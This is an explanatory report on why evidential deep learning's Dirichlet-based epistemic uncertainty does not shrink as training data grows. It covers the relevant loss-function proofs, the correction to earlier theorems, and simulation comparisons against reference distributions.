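# Why evidential deep learning keeps reporting epistemic uncertainty however much data it is trained on

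## Dirichlet outputs and the two kinds of uncertainty

Evidential deep learning trains neural-network classifiers to output an estimate of uncertainty with each prediction. An ordinary classifier returns one probability per class, whereas an evidential network returns a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Users read the spread of that distribution as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data should reduce. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced the method. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024) lists later applications in computer vision, language processing, medicine, physics and chemistry.

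For a wide class of evidential deep learning methods, the reported epistemic uncertainty on familiar inputs does not shrink as the training set grows. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) proved that training pulls the output towards a target that does not depend on the size of the dataset, and they found the same in experiments. This matters to anyone who uses the estimate to decide whether a system should act by itself or pass the decision to a human.

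### A coin of unknown bias

Someone predicting the first toss of a coin is uncertain for two reasons. The coin may be biased, and they don't know by how much or in which direction. Even if they knew the bias exactly, they still couldn't be sure how the coin would land.

Someone predicting a coin toss faces two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the true probability of heads, and repeated tossing reduces it, though slowly. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the error of the estimated probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n tosses, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many tosses. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, which more data cannot remove. If the coin is fair, epistemic uncertainty approaches zero as the number of tosses grows, but aleatoric uncertainty stays at its maximum because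 the next toss is still a 50–50 gamble.

In classification, each input x is like a coin in that it has a true label distribution, η(x), which gives the actual probability of each class. If annotators disagree about a blurry scan, or the scan lacks the detail needed to settle the diagnosis, η(x) gives probability to more than one class. This spread is aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about η(x) itself.

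The coin analogy is inexact because, as Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) point out in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, a coin gives many observations of the same probability, while a machine-learning dataset usually has at most one label for any exact input. One label is not enough to estimate a probability, so learning works only because the method assumes that similar inputs have similar label distributions. Labels on nearby inputs then count as partial evidence about a given input, and how much they should count depends on the model.

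For that reason epistemic uncertainty has no ground-truth value. Bengs and colleagues stress that it is a property of the learner, not the data. A more flexible model, or one with weaker prior assumptions, should be more uncertain after seeing the same examples. It is therefore hard to say that an estimate of, for instance, 0.04 on one image is wrong, but one can check how the estimate changes as the learner gets more data.

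### The Dirichlet distribution

Expressing uncertainty about a probability requires a distribution over probabilities, called a second-order distribution (or "meta distribution" in some papers). Evidential classifiers nearly always use the Dirichlet.

With K classes, a Dirichlet has K positive concentration parameters, α₁ to α_K, whose sum is the total concentration, S. The average probability that the distribution assigns to class k is α_k/S. The larger S is, the more tightly the distribution is concentrated around its average. With two classes, the Dirichlet is called the Beta distribution. Beta(1,1) is flat, meaning every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, while Beta(50,50) is a narrow hump around one half.

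Both of those have an average of 0.5, so an ordinary classifier would output 0.5 in either case, and its user could not tell an ambiguous input from an unknown one. The second-order distribution distinguishes the two cases, which is much of its appeal.

If the prior is a Dirichlet, applying Bayes' rule to observed labels gives another Dirichlet, whose parameters are the old ones plus the label counts. In their survey *Prior and Posterior Networks*, Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) write this rule as β_k = α_k + N_k, where α_k is the prior parameter for class k, N_k is the number of times that class has been observed, and β_k is the updated parameter. So one can read a Dirichlet's parameters as counts that combine imaginary observations, which stand for the prior, with real ones.

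### How a network produces evidence

Sensoy and colleagues took over this tally and let a neural network fill it in. For each input:

1. The last layer of the network produces K numbers. In place of the usual softmax, which would turn them into probabilities, an activation function such as ReLU sets any negative number to zero. The K results are the evidence, e₁ to e_K.
2. The method adds a fixed amount of prior evidence, α₀, to each class. In the original version it is 1 per class, so α_k = e_k + 1.
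3. The predicted probability of class k is α_k/S.

The paper gives an example with ten classes. If the network outputs no evidence for any class, every α_k is 1, S is 10, and the Dirichlet is flat. If it outputs 40 units of evidence for the first class and none for the rest, α_1 is 41 and the other nine parameters are 1. S is then 50, and the first class gets a probability of 41/50, or 0.82.

The total prior evidence is called the prior weight, W. It equals K when each class gets 1, and Chen and colleagues observe that most later work has kept this value.

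The network was meant to learn which patterns support which class. In an example from Sensoy and colleagues, a large circle in an image of a handwritten digit might add evidence for zero. But the word "evidence" can mislead here. A network outputs 40 because gradient descent has found weights for which 40 gives a low training loss, whereas a Bayesian reaches a count of 40 by observing 40 labels. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls these outputs pseudo-counts. The architecture doesn't tie them to the number of training examples, so whether they grow with the dataset depends on the loss function.

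### Why people adopted it

The main attraction of evidential deep learning was that it needed less computation. Established methods estimate epistemic uncertainty from model uncertainty, which is the variation among the networks that the same training procedure could have produced from the available data. An ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and measures how much they disagree. A Bayesian neural network keeps a distribution over its weights and averages over samples from it. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through one network many times, switching off random units each time. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, name the computation these methods require as the obstacle to industrial use in fields such as autonomous driving and medical diagnosis. An evidential network needs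 only one set of weights and one forward pass, and its uncertainty is calculated with a closed-form formula.

The early demonstrations were also persuasive. Sensoy and colleagues rotated a handwritten 1 step by step. A standard network classified it as a 2 with high probability between about 60 and 100 degrees, whereas the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply from about 50 degrees. In a smaller example, Ulmer and colleagues used measurements of iris petals to compare an ensemble of 50 networks, 50 dropout predictions and a single evidential network on a point far from all the training data. The ensemble and the dropout predictions favoured two of the three species, but the evidential network gave an almost flat Dirichlet, which is sensible for a flower unlike any in the dataset.

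Both demonstrations concern out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which differ in kind from the training data. They show that uncertainty rises as inputs become less like that data. Neither varies the amount of training data, so they don't show whether uncertainty about in-distribution inputs falls as examples accumulate.

### Two measures of epistemic uncertainty

Papers in this field mostly reduce the spread of the Dirichlet to a single number, in one of two ways.

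The simpler measure is vacuity, u = W/S, the share of the total concentration S that comes from the prior weight W. It is 1 with no evidence, and 10/50, or 0.2, in the ten-class example with 40 units of evidence. Sensoy and colleagues used this measure and called it the epistemic uncertainty of the classification.

The more usual one is mutual information. It starts from entropy, the standard measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. This report gives entropy in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms; a fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions:

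I = −Σ (α_k/S) · [ln(α_k/S) − ψ(α_k + 1) + ψ(S + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The first entropy covers all the uncertainty about the next label. The second covers what would remain, on average, if someone revealed the true class probabilities, so it serves as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The difference is what one more label would be expected to teach about the class probabilities. If the learner already knows them well, one more label teaches next to nothing.

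For large S the formula becomes much simpler. Liu and colleagues use the fact that ψ(x + 1) is close to ln x + 1/(2x) when x is large. Substitute that and the logarithms cancel. Each of the K classes leaves a term of 1/(2S), the last part of the formula takes away one such term, and the result is

I ≈ (K − 1)/(2S).

Once S is large, mutual information depends only on the total concentration and the number of classes, not on the true class probabilities, and it is proportional to vacuity. The approximation requires every α_k to be large, not only their sum. In the ten-class example, where nine of the parameters are still 1, it gives 0.090 nats, while the exact formula gives 0.076.

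The approximation also gives the total concentration from the mutual information. A two-class network that outputs a mutual information of 0.005 nats has a total concentration of about 100, which corresponds to the confidence a person would have after counting roughly a hundred labels.

### The Bayesian who counts labels

The baseline is a learner that only counts outcomes. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, and the learner starts with prior evidence of 1 for heads and 1 for tails. After nine heads and one tail, its belief is Beta(10,2). The average prediction for heads is 10/12, which has an entropy of 0.4506 nats. The entropy averaged over the belief is 0.4124 nats, and the difference, 0.0382 nats, is the mutual information. The table continues the calculation, assuming exactly nine in ten tosses land heads.

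| Labels counted | Belief | Average probability of heads | Aleatoric part (nats) | Mutual information (nats) | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 1 |
| 10 | Beta(10, 2) | 0.833 | 0.412 | 0.038 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | Beta(901, 101) | 0.899 | 0.326 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | Beta(90,001, 10,001) | 0.900 | 0.325 | 0.000005 | 0.00002 |

The aleatoric part settles at 0.325 nats, the entropy of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Mutual information, which measures the epistemic part, keeps falling. From 1,000 labels onwards, it drops by a factor of 100 when the amount of data grows by the same factor.

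The prior's influence shrinks as labels accumulate because the prior is counted only once. Its two imaginary observations make up a sixth of the total after ten labels and a negligible share after 100,000. Bengs and colleagues note that the loss usually used to train an evidential network instead applies the prior again for every training example.

### What the estimate should do as data grows

Bengs and colleagues turned this expectation into two formal conditions on the second-order distribution a learner has after N labels. First, its uncertainty, averaged over possible datasets, must never rise as N grows, and must fall at some point. Second, as N goes to infinity, the distribution must converge to a point mass at the true class probabilities.

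Mutual information falls only on average as data accumulate, so a single observation can raise it. Someone who starts from Beta(1,1) and sees 99 heads in a row has a mutual information of 0.0042 nats. If the next toss is a tail, it rises to 0.0045, because the unexpected result makes the probability of tails more uncertain. A level that stays the same while the dataset grows a thousandfold is a defect, but a single rise like this is not.

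Shen and colleagues add that, while epistemic uncertainty should vanish on in-distribution inputs as the data grows, the second-order distribution should stay spread out on OOD inputs. The counting learner behaves this way too. After 100,000 tosses of one coin, its belief about a second, untossed coin is still Beta(1,1), because tossing the first gives no information about the second.

Some researchers do not hold the spread of the Dirichlet to this standard. A full Bayesian treatment would also include uncertainty about the network's weights, which evidential networks omit because they use a single trained set of weights. Ulmer and colleagues, and later Liu and colleagues, therefore call the uncertainty expressed by the Dirichlet "distributional" and reserve "epistemic" for uncertainty about the weights. Under these definitions, a spread that never vanishes is not a contradiction. But Sensoy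 and colleagues presented their measure as epistemic uncertainty, Gao and colleagues report that most current discussions still treat it that way, and Shen and colleagues class distributional uncertainty as a kind of epistemic uncertainty that ought to vanish on familiar inputs. Whatever the name, someone deciding whether to collect more data or call in a human needs a measure that falls when the learner has seen enough data.

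## Proofs about training with unlimited data

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, so a proof about the minimum of the loss shows where training leads if it succeeds. Most evidential losses have two terms for each training example. The data term measures how well the Dirichlet predicts the observed label. To picture it, draw a set of class probabilities π from the Dirichlet, score it against the label y with an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy, −ln π_y, and average the score over many draws. The other term is a regulariser, which pulls the Dirichlet towards the prior. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that equals zero only when the two are identical. With cross-entropy, the loss for one example is

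E[−ln π_y] + λ · KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(α₀))

where E is the average over draws from Dir(α) and λ is the regulariser strength. Dir(α₀) is the prior, usually the flat Dirichlet. A narrow Dirichlet is far from a flat one, so the regulariser makes confidence costly, and λ sets the price.

### Three theorems and a correction

In 2022 Bengs and colleagues asked whether a learner that minimises such a loss can meet their two requirements, falling uncertainty and convergence to a point mass at the true class probabilities. They considered repeated labels of a single input, as in the coin example, and proved three theorems, each showing that the learner fails for a different range of λ.

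Theorem 1 covers training without the regulariser (λ = 0), where the minimiser is always a point mass, even after one label. The proof relies on the convexity of the usual losses, which means that the average loss of several predictions is never lower than the loss of their average. Suppose a second-order distribution gives equal weight to two values for the probability of heads, 0.7 and 0.9. A point mass at their average, 0.8, has a lower cross-entropy than the distribution's average whether the coin lands heads (0.223 against 0.231) or tails (1.609 against 1.753).

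By Theorem 2, if λ is above a threshold, the minimiser does not become a point mass even with unlimited labels. By Theorem 3, if λ is below another threshold, the minimiser is a point mass however few labels there are, just as it is without a regulariser. Bengs and colleagues acknowledged that there might be a gap between the thresholds where neither theorem applies.

Two of the three proofs, those of Theorems 2 and 3, wrongly take the differential entropy of a point mass to be 0, as Shen and colleagues pointed out in an appendix. This entropy matters because, with a flat prior, the KL divergence in the regulariser equals minus the differential entropy of the second-order distribution, up to a constant. Differential entropy is entropy for continuous quantities, and unlike ordinary entropy it can be negative. A flat distribution over an interval of width w has a differential entropy of ln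 w, which is 0 for a width of 1 and −4.6 for a width of 0.01. It falls without limit as the width approaches zero, so a point mass has a differential entropy of minus infinity.

With two classes, 0 is the differential entropy of the flat prior, so the proofs penalised complete certainty no more than complete ignorance. In fact, a point mass has infinite loss whenever λ is above zero and can never be the minimiser, so Theorem 3 does not hold. Theorem 2's conclusion that the second-order distribution keeps some width however much data there is still holds, and it applies to every λ above zero, not only large values. Theorem 1 is unaffected because the loss has no entropy term when λ = 0.

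Bengs and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Shen and colleagues thank Bengs for discussions of the literature, so he may well have known of their criticism. Bengs and both his co-authors on the 2022 paper also worked on *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024), which dates from the same period as the correction. Its main text restates the two requirements and generalises Theorem 1 but does not mention an error. Little can be inferred from this omission, since the two papers were written concurrently. The main criticism of evidential deep learning no longer depends on the faulty proofs, because Shen and colleagues derived the minimiser exactly.

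### Several losses with one target

The Prior Networks loss was designed to produce a sharp Dirichlet on familiar inputs and a flat one on unfamiliar inputs. The Belief Matching loss comes from variational inference, which approximates Bayesian calculations by optimisation. The Posterior Networks loss comes from a general theory of how to update beliefs. The table gives the loss that each method applies to a labelled in-distribution example.

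| Method | Loss for one example with label y |
|---|---|
| Prior Networks, reverse-KL version | KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(α₀ + ν·e_y)) |
| Belief Matching | E[−ln π_y] + λ · KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(α₀)) |
| Posterior Networks | E[−ln π_y] − λ · h(Dir(α)) |

Here e_y is a list of K numbers with a 1 for the observed class and 0 for the rest, h is differential entropy, and ν is a positive number the designer chooses. In their Theorem 4.1, Shen and colleagues proved that these losses have the same minimiser if the prior is flat and ν = 1/λ. The proof relies almost entirely on the formula for the Dirichlet density, which at π is proportional to the product of the terms π_k^(α_k − 1).

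The losses of Posterior Networks and Belief Matching are the easiest pair to show equivalent. The flat Dirichlet over K classes has constant density (K − 1)!, so the KL divergence of Dir(α) from it is −h(Dir(α)) − ln (K − 1)!. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant, which does not affect training.

To get from Belief Matching to Prior Networks, multiply the loss by ν, which also leaves the minimiser unchanged. The KL divergence is itself an average over draws from Dir(α), namely the average of the log of the ratio between the two densities. Everything can then go under one average:

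E[ln Dir(π; α) − ln(Dir(π; α₀) · π_y^ν)]

Multiplying the prior density by π_y^ν adds ν to the exponent of the observed class, which gives the density of Dir(α₀ + ν·e_y) up to a normalising constant. So, up to an additive constant, the whole expression is the KL divergence between the network's output and Dir(α₀ + ν·e_y), which is the Prior Networks loss.

In this form, each training example pulls the output towards the Dirichlet that a Bayesian would hold after seeing ν labels, all of the observed class. If ν is 1, this is the ordinary Bayesian update for one label. In practice ν is much larger. Shen and colleagues give values of 100 and 1,000 for Prior Networks, and their own default of λ = 0.0001 corresponds to ν = 10,000.

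A single input can have different labels on different occasions, so the examples pull in different directions. Their Theorem 5.1 gives the result. Over many labels of the same input, class k appears with frequency η_k, its true probability. Averaging the loss over labels means averaging the term ν·ln π_y, which gives the sum of ν·η_k·ln π_k over the classes. Each class's exponent therefore rises by ν·η_k, and the average loss becomes

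KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(α₀ + ν·η)) + constant.

A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are identical, so the minimiser is

α = α₀ + ν·η(x).

The total concentration is the sum of these parameters, S = W + ν, where W is the prior weight. The designer sets W and ν before training, so neither depends on the dataset or the true label distribution η. The distribution η determines only how the network should divide the ν units of evidence among the classes.

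In 2026, Liu and colleagues, who defend evidential deep learning, derived the same objective from a tempered posterior, a Bayesian update in which each observation counts τ times instead of once. Their τ is the same quantity as ν. They regard this as a principled Bayesian foundation for the method, but they accept that the resulting uncertainty does not go to zero with unlimited data. So the two sides agree on the mathematics here and disagree about what to call the quantity that remains.

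### Losses with other targets

Theorem 5.1 does not require cross-entropy. For any prior and any likelihood, the target is proportional to

prior(π) · exp(ν · average of ln p(y | π)),

where the average is over labels drawn from η. Shen and colleagues used the general form to cover the squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues, treating squared error as the logarithm of a Gaussian likelihood. Expanding the square shows that with a flat prior the target is then proportional to exp(−ν·‖π − η‖²), if ν again stands for 1/λ. This is a bell-shaped hill around the true class probabilities, cut off at the edges of the space of possible probabilities. It isn't a Dirichlet, so the network can only approximate it, but its width depends on ν and not on the number of examples. The same proof covers some evidential methods for regression and for counts.

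The analysis by Shen and colleagues simplifies the original loss by penalising all evidence. The regulariser of Sensoy and colleagues, as given in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026), removes the correct class's evidence before computing the KL divergence, so it penalises only evidence for wrong classes. The fixed target is therefore an exact result for Belief Matching and its equivalents, but it applies less directly to the original method. The theorem does not cover a later variant that uses Fisher information.

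The first version of Prior Networks used the KL divergence in the other direction, called forward KL. Shen and colleagues showed that its target is a mixture of Dirichlets, one for each class, instead of a single Dirichlet between them. This target doesn't depend on the size of the dataset either. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, with ν = 10, the mixture is 90% Beta(11,1) and 10% Beta(1,11). A single Beta distribution cannot have both peaks, so the network has to spread its prediction out to cover them, which can reduce its accuracy.

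### What the theorem assumes

The result assumes that training reaches the global minimum of the loss, that the network is flexible enough to output the best α for every input separately, and that there is unlimited data. No real network meets all three conditions.

The same derivation works for limited data. Suppose the learner has N labels for one input, and class k makes up a fraction f_k of them. Replacing η with f gives the minimiser α₀ + ν·f, and the total concentration is still W + ν. More labels bring f closer to η, which moves the centre of the distribution towards its position under unlimited data but does not narrow the distribution.

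Most datasets have only one label per input. A perfectly flexible network would then memorise the labels and output α₀ + ν·e_y for each training example, with the same total concentration. Real networks average over the labels of similar inputs and so come closer to η, but under this loss that improves the estimate of the probabilities without narrowing the Dirichlet.

The flexibility condition matters more for Posterior Networks, because their architecture includes the size of the dataset. The evidence for a class is the number of training examples in that class multiplied by an estimate of how densely those examples cluster around the input. If the density estimate stayed the same, ten times the data would give ten times the evidence, much as it does for a Bayesian who counts labels. But the loss is still minimized when the total evidence is ν. To reach that minimum, the network has to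 learn density estimates that fall as the dataset grows, which it could do by spreading the inputs out more widely in its internal representation. Only experiments can show how far training cancels the effect of the built-in count.

Gradient descent also does not always reach the global minimum. A network whose training stops early may have a total concentration far from W + ν. The theorem gives the direction in which training moves the total concentration, which more data does not change.

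The theorem also does not cover inputs that never occur in training. The extra term in Prior Networks pulls the output towards the prior on a chosen set of out-of-distribution examples, but if those are distinct from the familiar inputs, it does not affect the target for familiar ones. The other losses in the table have no such term, so minimizing them does not determine the output away from the training data. There, the output depends on the architecture and the course of training.

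A neural network with a different design can lose its epistemic uncertainty when trained on unlimited data. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) describes a model that takes an extra random input, each value of which selects a different plausible predictor. Epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement between these predictors, measured by mutual information. If the model can represent the true process and its parameters converge to the correct values, the predictors come to agree and the mutual information goes to zero. The uncertainty vanishes here even though these assumptions are at least as idealised as the ones behind the fixed target.

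### The coin again

For two classes with true probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a Beta(1,1) prior and λ = 0.1, ν is 10 and the target is Beta(1 + 10 × 0.9, 1 + 10 × 0.1), or Beta(10,2). The Bayesian who counts labels holds the same belief after seeing nine labels of the first class and one of the second. Its mutual information is 0.038 nats.

The Bayesian's uncertainty keeps falling as more labels are added. If the data keep the same nine-to-one proportion, the minimiser of the evidential loss is Beta(10,2) whether there are ten labels, a thousand or 100,000. At 100,000 labels, its reported epistemic uncertainty is more than 7,000 times as high as the Bayesian's.

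Chance variation in the proportion of heads slightly affects epistemic uncertainty. After one toss, the minimiser is Beta(11,1) or Beta(1,11), and either has a mutual information of 0.035 nats. With unlimited tosses, the mutual information is 0.038 nats. Measured this way, average epistemic uncertainty in this example is slightly higher with unlimited data than with one observation, which violates the requirement that it never rise on average. This calculation does not rely on the faulty Theorem 3. Vacuity stays at 2/12, or 0.17, throughout.

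The average prediction is wrong too. Beta(10,2) gives heads a probability of 10/12, or 0.83, when the true figure is 0.9. In general, the prediction is an average of the true probabilities and the prior's, weighted ν to W. This bias is permanent, whereas the same kind of bias in a Bayesian's prediction fades as labels accumulate.

A smaller λ reduces both problems, as the following calculation for the same coin shows.

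| λ | ν | Output with unlimited data | Average probability of heads | Aleatoric part (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Beta(1.9, 1.1) | 0.633 | 0.519 | 0.138 |
| 0.1 | 10 | Beta(10, 2) | 0.833 | 0.412 | 0.038 |
| 0.01 | 100 | Beta(91, 11) | 0.892 | 0.337 | 0.0048 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | Beta(9,001, 1,001) | 0.900 | 0.325 | 0.00005 |
| 0 | no limit | Point mass at 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.325 | 0 |

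Every row describes the same coin and the same unlimited supply of data, yet the reported epistemic uncertainty ranges from 0.138 nats to zero, depending on a number someone chose before training. The aleatoric part also varies, although it is a property of the coin and should be 0.325 nats whatever the settings. Shen and colleagues concluded that these methods measure neither kind of uncertainty faithfully. But with a very small λ, the error in the aleatoric part becomes negligible, so in practice their criticism of that part matters less than their criticism of the epistemic part.

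The bias in the prediction grows with the number of classes, because the usual prior adds 1 for each. With 100 classes and ν = 100, a class with a true probability of 0.9 gets a predicted probability of 91/200, or 0.455. The ranking of the classes doesn't change, since a class with a higher true probability always has a higher concentration parameter. A network can therefore pick the right class as often as an ordinary classifier while reporting badly distorted probabilities. For the same reason, its accuracy can keep improving with more data while its reported uncertainty stays the same.

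### Why the size of the dataset drops out

The cause is how often the loss applies the prior. Bayes' rule can itself be written as a minimisation. For N labels, the Bayesian posterior is the distribution that minimises

(sum of N data terms) + KL(distribution ‖ prior).

Here the prior term appears only once, whereas an evidential loss has a regulariser in every example. Summed over the same N labels, it is

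(sum of N data terms) + N · λ · KL(distribution ‖ prior).

Now both parts grow in proportion to N. Dividing the expression by N doesn't move the minimum, and it leaves an average data term plus λ times the KL divergence, neither of which grows with the number of examples.

In effect, the loss divides the label counts by N·λ before adding them to the prior. With λ = 0.1 and 1,000 labels, it gives the prior term a weight of 100, compared with 1 in Bayes' rule, so the 1,000 labels count as 10. With 100,000 labels, the weight is 10,000 and the labels still count as 10. ν therefore acts as an assumed sample size, and the loss matches Bayes' rule only if the real number of labels equals ν.

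So with ν = 10, the output is too uncertain when there are more than ten labels and too confident when there are fewer. After a single head, a Bayesian who started from Beta(1,1) has Beta(2,1), while the evidential minimiser is Beta(11,1). With ν = 10,000 the overconfidence is much greater, because one label then counts as 10,000. A small λ makes the permanent uncertainty harder to notice on a large dataset, but makes the output nearly certain on a small one. For a network, which also learns from nearby examples, "the number of labels" has no exact meaning, so no single value of ν is correct for all inputs.

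A rough calculation shows how the two terms settle on a width within a single example. Suppose the Dirichlet has the right average and a large total concentration S. Its spread raises the expected data term by about (K − 1)/(2S), which is also the approximate mutual information. Meanwhile the KL divergence from a flat prior grows like (K − 1)/2 · ln S. The total of the two costs,

(K − 1)/(2S) + λ · (K − 1)/2 · ln S,

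is smallest at S = 1/λ, or ν. The exact answer is W + ν, which is nearly the same when ν is large. The cost of being too spread out and the cost of being too concentrated are both costs per example, and neither contains any information about how many other examples there are.

Bengs and colleagues saw this as the basic difficulty with such losses. A nearly flat second-order distribution is sensible after three labels but not after three million, yet the loss scores it the same way in both cases because it compares it with one label at a time. Reducing λ as the dataset grows would restore the dependence on N, but the designer would then be setting the level of uncertainty by hand. In a follow-up, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) found that second-order predictions seem to have no equivalent of a proper scoring rule, a loss that forecasters minimise by reporting what they really believe.

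Jürgens and colleagues rewrote the regularised problem as minimising the data term subject to a limit on the total uncertainty across all training examples. They call this limit an uncertainty budget. The optimiser can distribute the budget among the examples, but λ determines its size. They used this argument to prove that for any source of data there is some λ for which the output differs from the spread of predictions across retrained networks. This result is modest, since a different λ might give a closer match. The exact target derived by Shen and colleagues goes further because it gives the output for every λ.

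### Training without a regulariser

If the regulariser keeps the uncertainty from vanishing, the obvious response is to remove it. The bottom row of the coin table shows that as λ approaches zero, ν grows without limit and the target narrows to a point mass at the true probabilities.

With unlimited data, a point mass would be the correct answer. But Theorem 1 of Bengs and colleagues shows that, for repeated labels of one input, the minimiser is a point mass at any sample size. After three tosses that all land heads, it is a point mass at a heads probability of 1, which means complete confidence that the coin can never land tails. Three tosses predictably give a poor estimate, yet the learner reports no epistemic uncertainty about it.

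In their Theorem 3.3, Jürgens and colleagues extended the result from a single coin to networks that map inputs to second-order distributions, and from classification to regression and counts. They assumed that the ordinary loss is convex and that the network can approximate any such mapping. Under these assumptions, a network that outputs a point mass for every training input is among the minimisers, however small the training set.

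The formula for the squared-error loss shows why training pushes the network towards certainty. Hayta and colleagues write the squared error averaged over a Dirichlet as the sum of two parts. The first is the squared error of the average prediction, p. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet, which is the sum of p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1) over the classes. If the average prediction stays the same, increasing S leaves the first part unchanged and, unless that prediction is already completely certain, reduces the variance, however large S already is. For an average of 0.9 in a two-class problem, the variance part is 0.014 at S = 12 and 0.00015 at S = 1,200.

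A real network never reaches an infinite concentration, but its concentration can keep growing as it trains. Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks from different random starting weights on the same 1,000 examples of a two-class problem. Without a regulariser, the average concentration parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. With a regulariser, they grew far more slowly. The epistemic uncertainty that an unregularised network reports therefore depends on how long it has trained, so two people using the same data and architecture can get different estimates by stopping at different times.

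Hüllermeier, a co-author of both the 2022 and the 2024 papers, concluded in a seminar talk that a second-order predictor without a regulariser is in effect an ordinary classifier, and that any departure from that is "solely due to the regulariser". The data term always pushes towards less spread, and only the regulariser counteracts it. The same design can therefore report uncertainty that never goes away or no uncertainty at all, depending on λ rather than on the amount of data.

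Some practitioners accept this and use the method anyway. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a paper on inferring the relevance of search results from users' clicks, cites the point-mass proofs and acknowledges that its training does not, in theory, converge on an appropriate distribution. It adds an entropy regulariser and stops training early to keep the model from collapsing to a point. It presents the result as a useful proxy for uncertainty rather than a measurement of it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a review for physicists, warns that the epistemic component may not vanish with unlimited data, depending on the loss and the regulariser.

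## Simulations in which the true probabilities are known

The proofs describe the minimum of a loss, which a real network may never reach. Only experiments can show whether trained networks report the wrong amount of epistemic uncertainty. Ordinary test data, with one label per image, can test the average predicted probability but not the width of the distribution around it. Suppose a classifier gives each of a thousand images an average probability of 0.9 of showing a cat, and 900 of them do. The network could have output either Beta(9,1) or the much narrower Beta(900,100) for every image. Both predict 900 cats, so the labels can't show which width is right.

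Benchmarks mostly avoid this problem by testing the order of the estimates instead of their size. Multiplying all of a network's uncertainties by ten would not change its score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that separating the sources of epistemic uncertainty requires simulation, in which researchers can sample repeatedly from the process that generates the data.

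In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the true label distribution η(x) and can draw a fresh training set at any time. Training a network on each set shows how much its predictions depend on the particular examples it received. A very large real dataset allows a rough version of this. Jiménez and colleagues divided 1.2 million records of New York taxi trips into 100 separate training sets of about 12,000 and trained five networks on each. But the spread of those 500 predictions applies to networks trained on about 12,000 trips rather than all 1.2 million.

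### The reference distribution

Jürgens and colleagues used fresh training sets to define a standard of comparison, the reference distribution. For an input x and a dataset size N, the procedure is:

1. Draw a training set of N examples.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on it, which outputs a single set of class probabilities.
3. Record its prediction for x.
4. Repeat many times with new training sets of the same size.

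The recorded predictions form the reference distribution. If most classifiers give x a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, an evidential network trained on just one of those datasets should report a distribution of about that width.

Jürgens and colleagues present the reference distribution as what one might expect from an evidential network whose architecture, loss and optimiser are compatible with those of the ordinary classifier. They do not present it as the ground truth about epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on those three choices.

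The definition covers chance in the data but not chance in training, such as the random starting weights. Jiménez and colleagues extended it to include both, training ten networks from different starting weights on each of 20 simulated datasets. Neither version includes bias, the error that all the retrained networks share. If every network smooths away the same bump in the true curve, their predictions agree and the reference distribution is narrow, although all of them are wrong. In Jiménez and colleagues' simulation, the spread shrank with more data where the true function was hard to learn, but the predictions there stayed far from the truth. An estimate somewhat wider than the reference distribution is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

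### A curve with one input

Jürgens and colleagues simulated a classification problem in which each input is one number x, drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.5. The probability of a positive label is 0.5 + 0.4·sin(2πx), which rises from 0.5 at x = 0 to 0.9 at x = 0.25, then falls back to 0.5 at x = 0.5. The curve is smooth, but the labels are so noisy that estimating it precisely takes a lot of data.

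The training sets had 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. For each size, 100 ordinary networks, each trained on a fresh dataset, were used to approximate the reference distribution. The evidential networks had the same architecture, with two hidden layers, but gave two outputs instead of one, which were the parameters of a Beta distribution. Training lasted 5,000 passes through the data, and the regularised version used an entropy regulariser with λ = 0.01.

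Without the regulariser, the evidential networks produced almost no spread, even with only 100 examples. Adding it widened the spread, but the result still differed substantially from the reference distribution, especially above x = 0.5, where there was no training data. These patterns held at all three dataset sizes.

The fixed target accounts for the mismatch on in-distribution inputs. With λ = 0.01, ν is 100, so the target is Beta(51,51) at x = 0 and Beta(91,11) at x = 0.25. Their standard deviations are 0.049 and 0.031, whether there are 100 training examples or 1,000. If the spread of the retrained networks follows the usual 1/√N rule, it should shrink by a factor of about three over that range. The target's standard deviation and this spread may coincide at some dataset size, but they will differ again as the dataset grows.

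Jürgens and colleagues also measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They calculated it at 100 evenly spaced inputs from 0 to 1, for λ = 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The distance was relatively high whether or not there was training data nearby, and changing λ made little difference.

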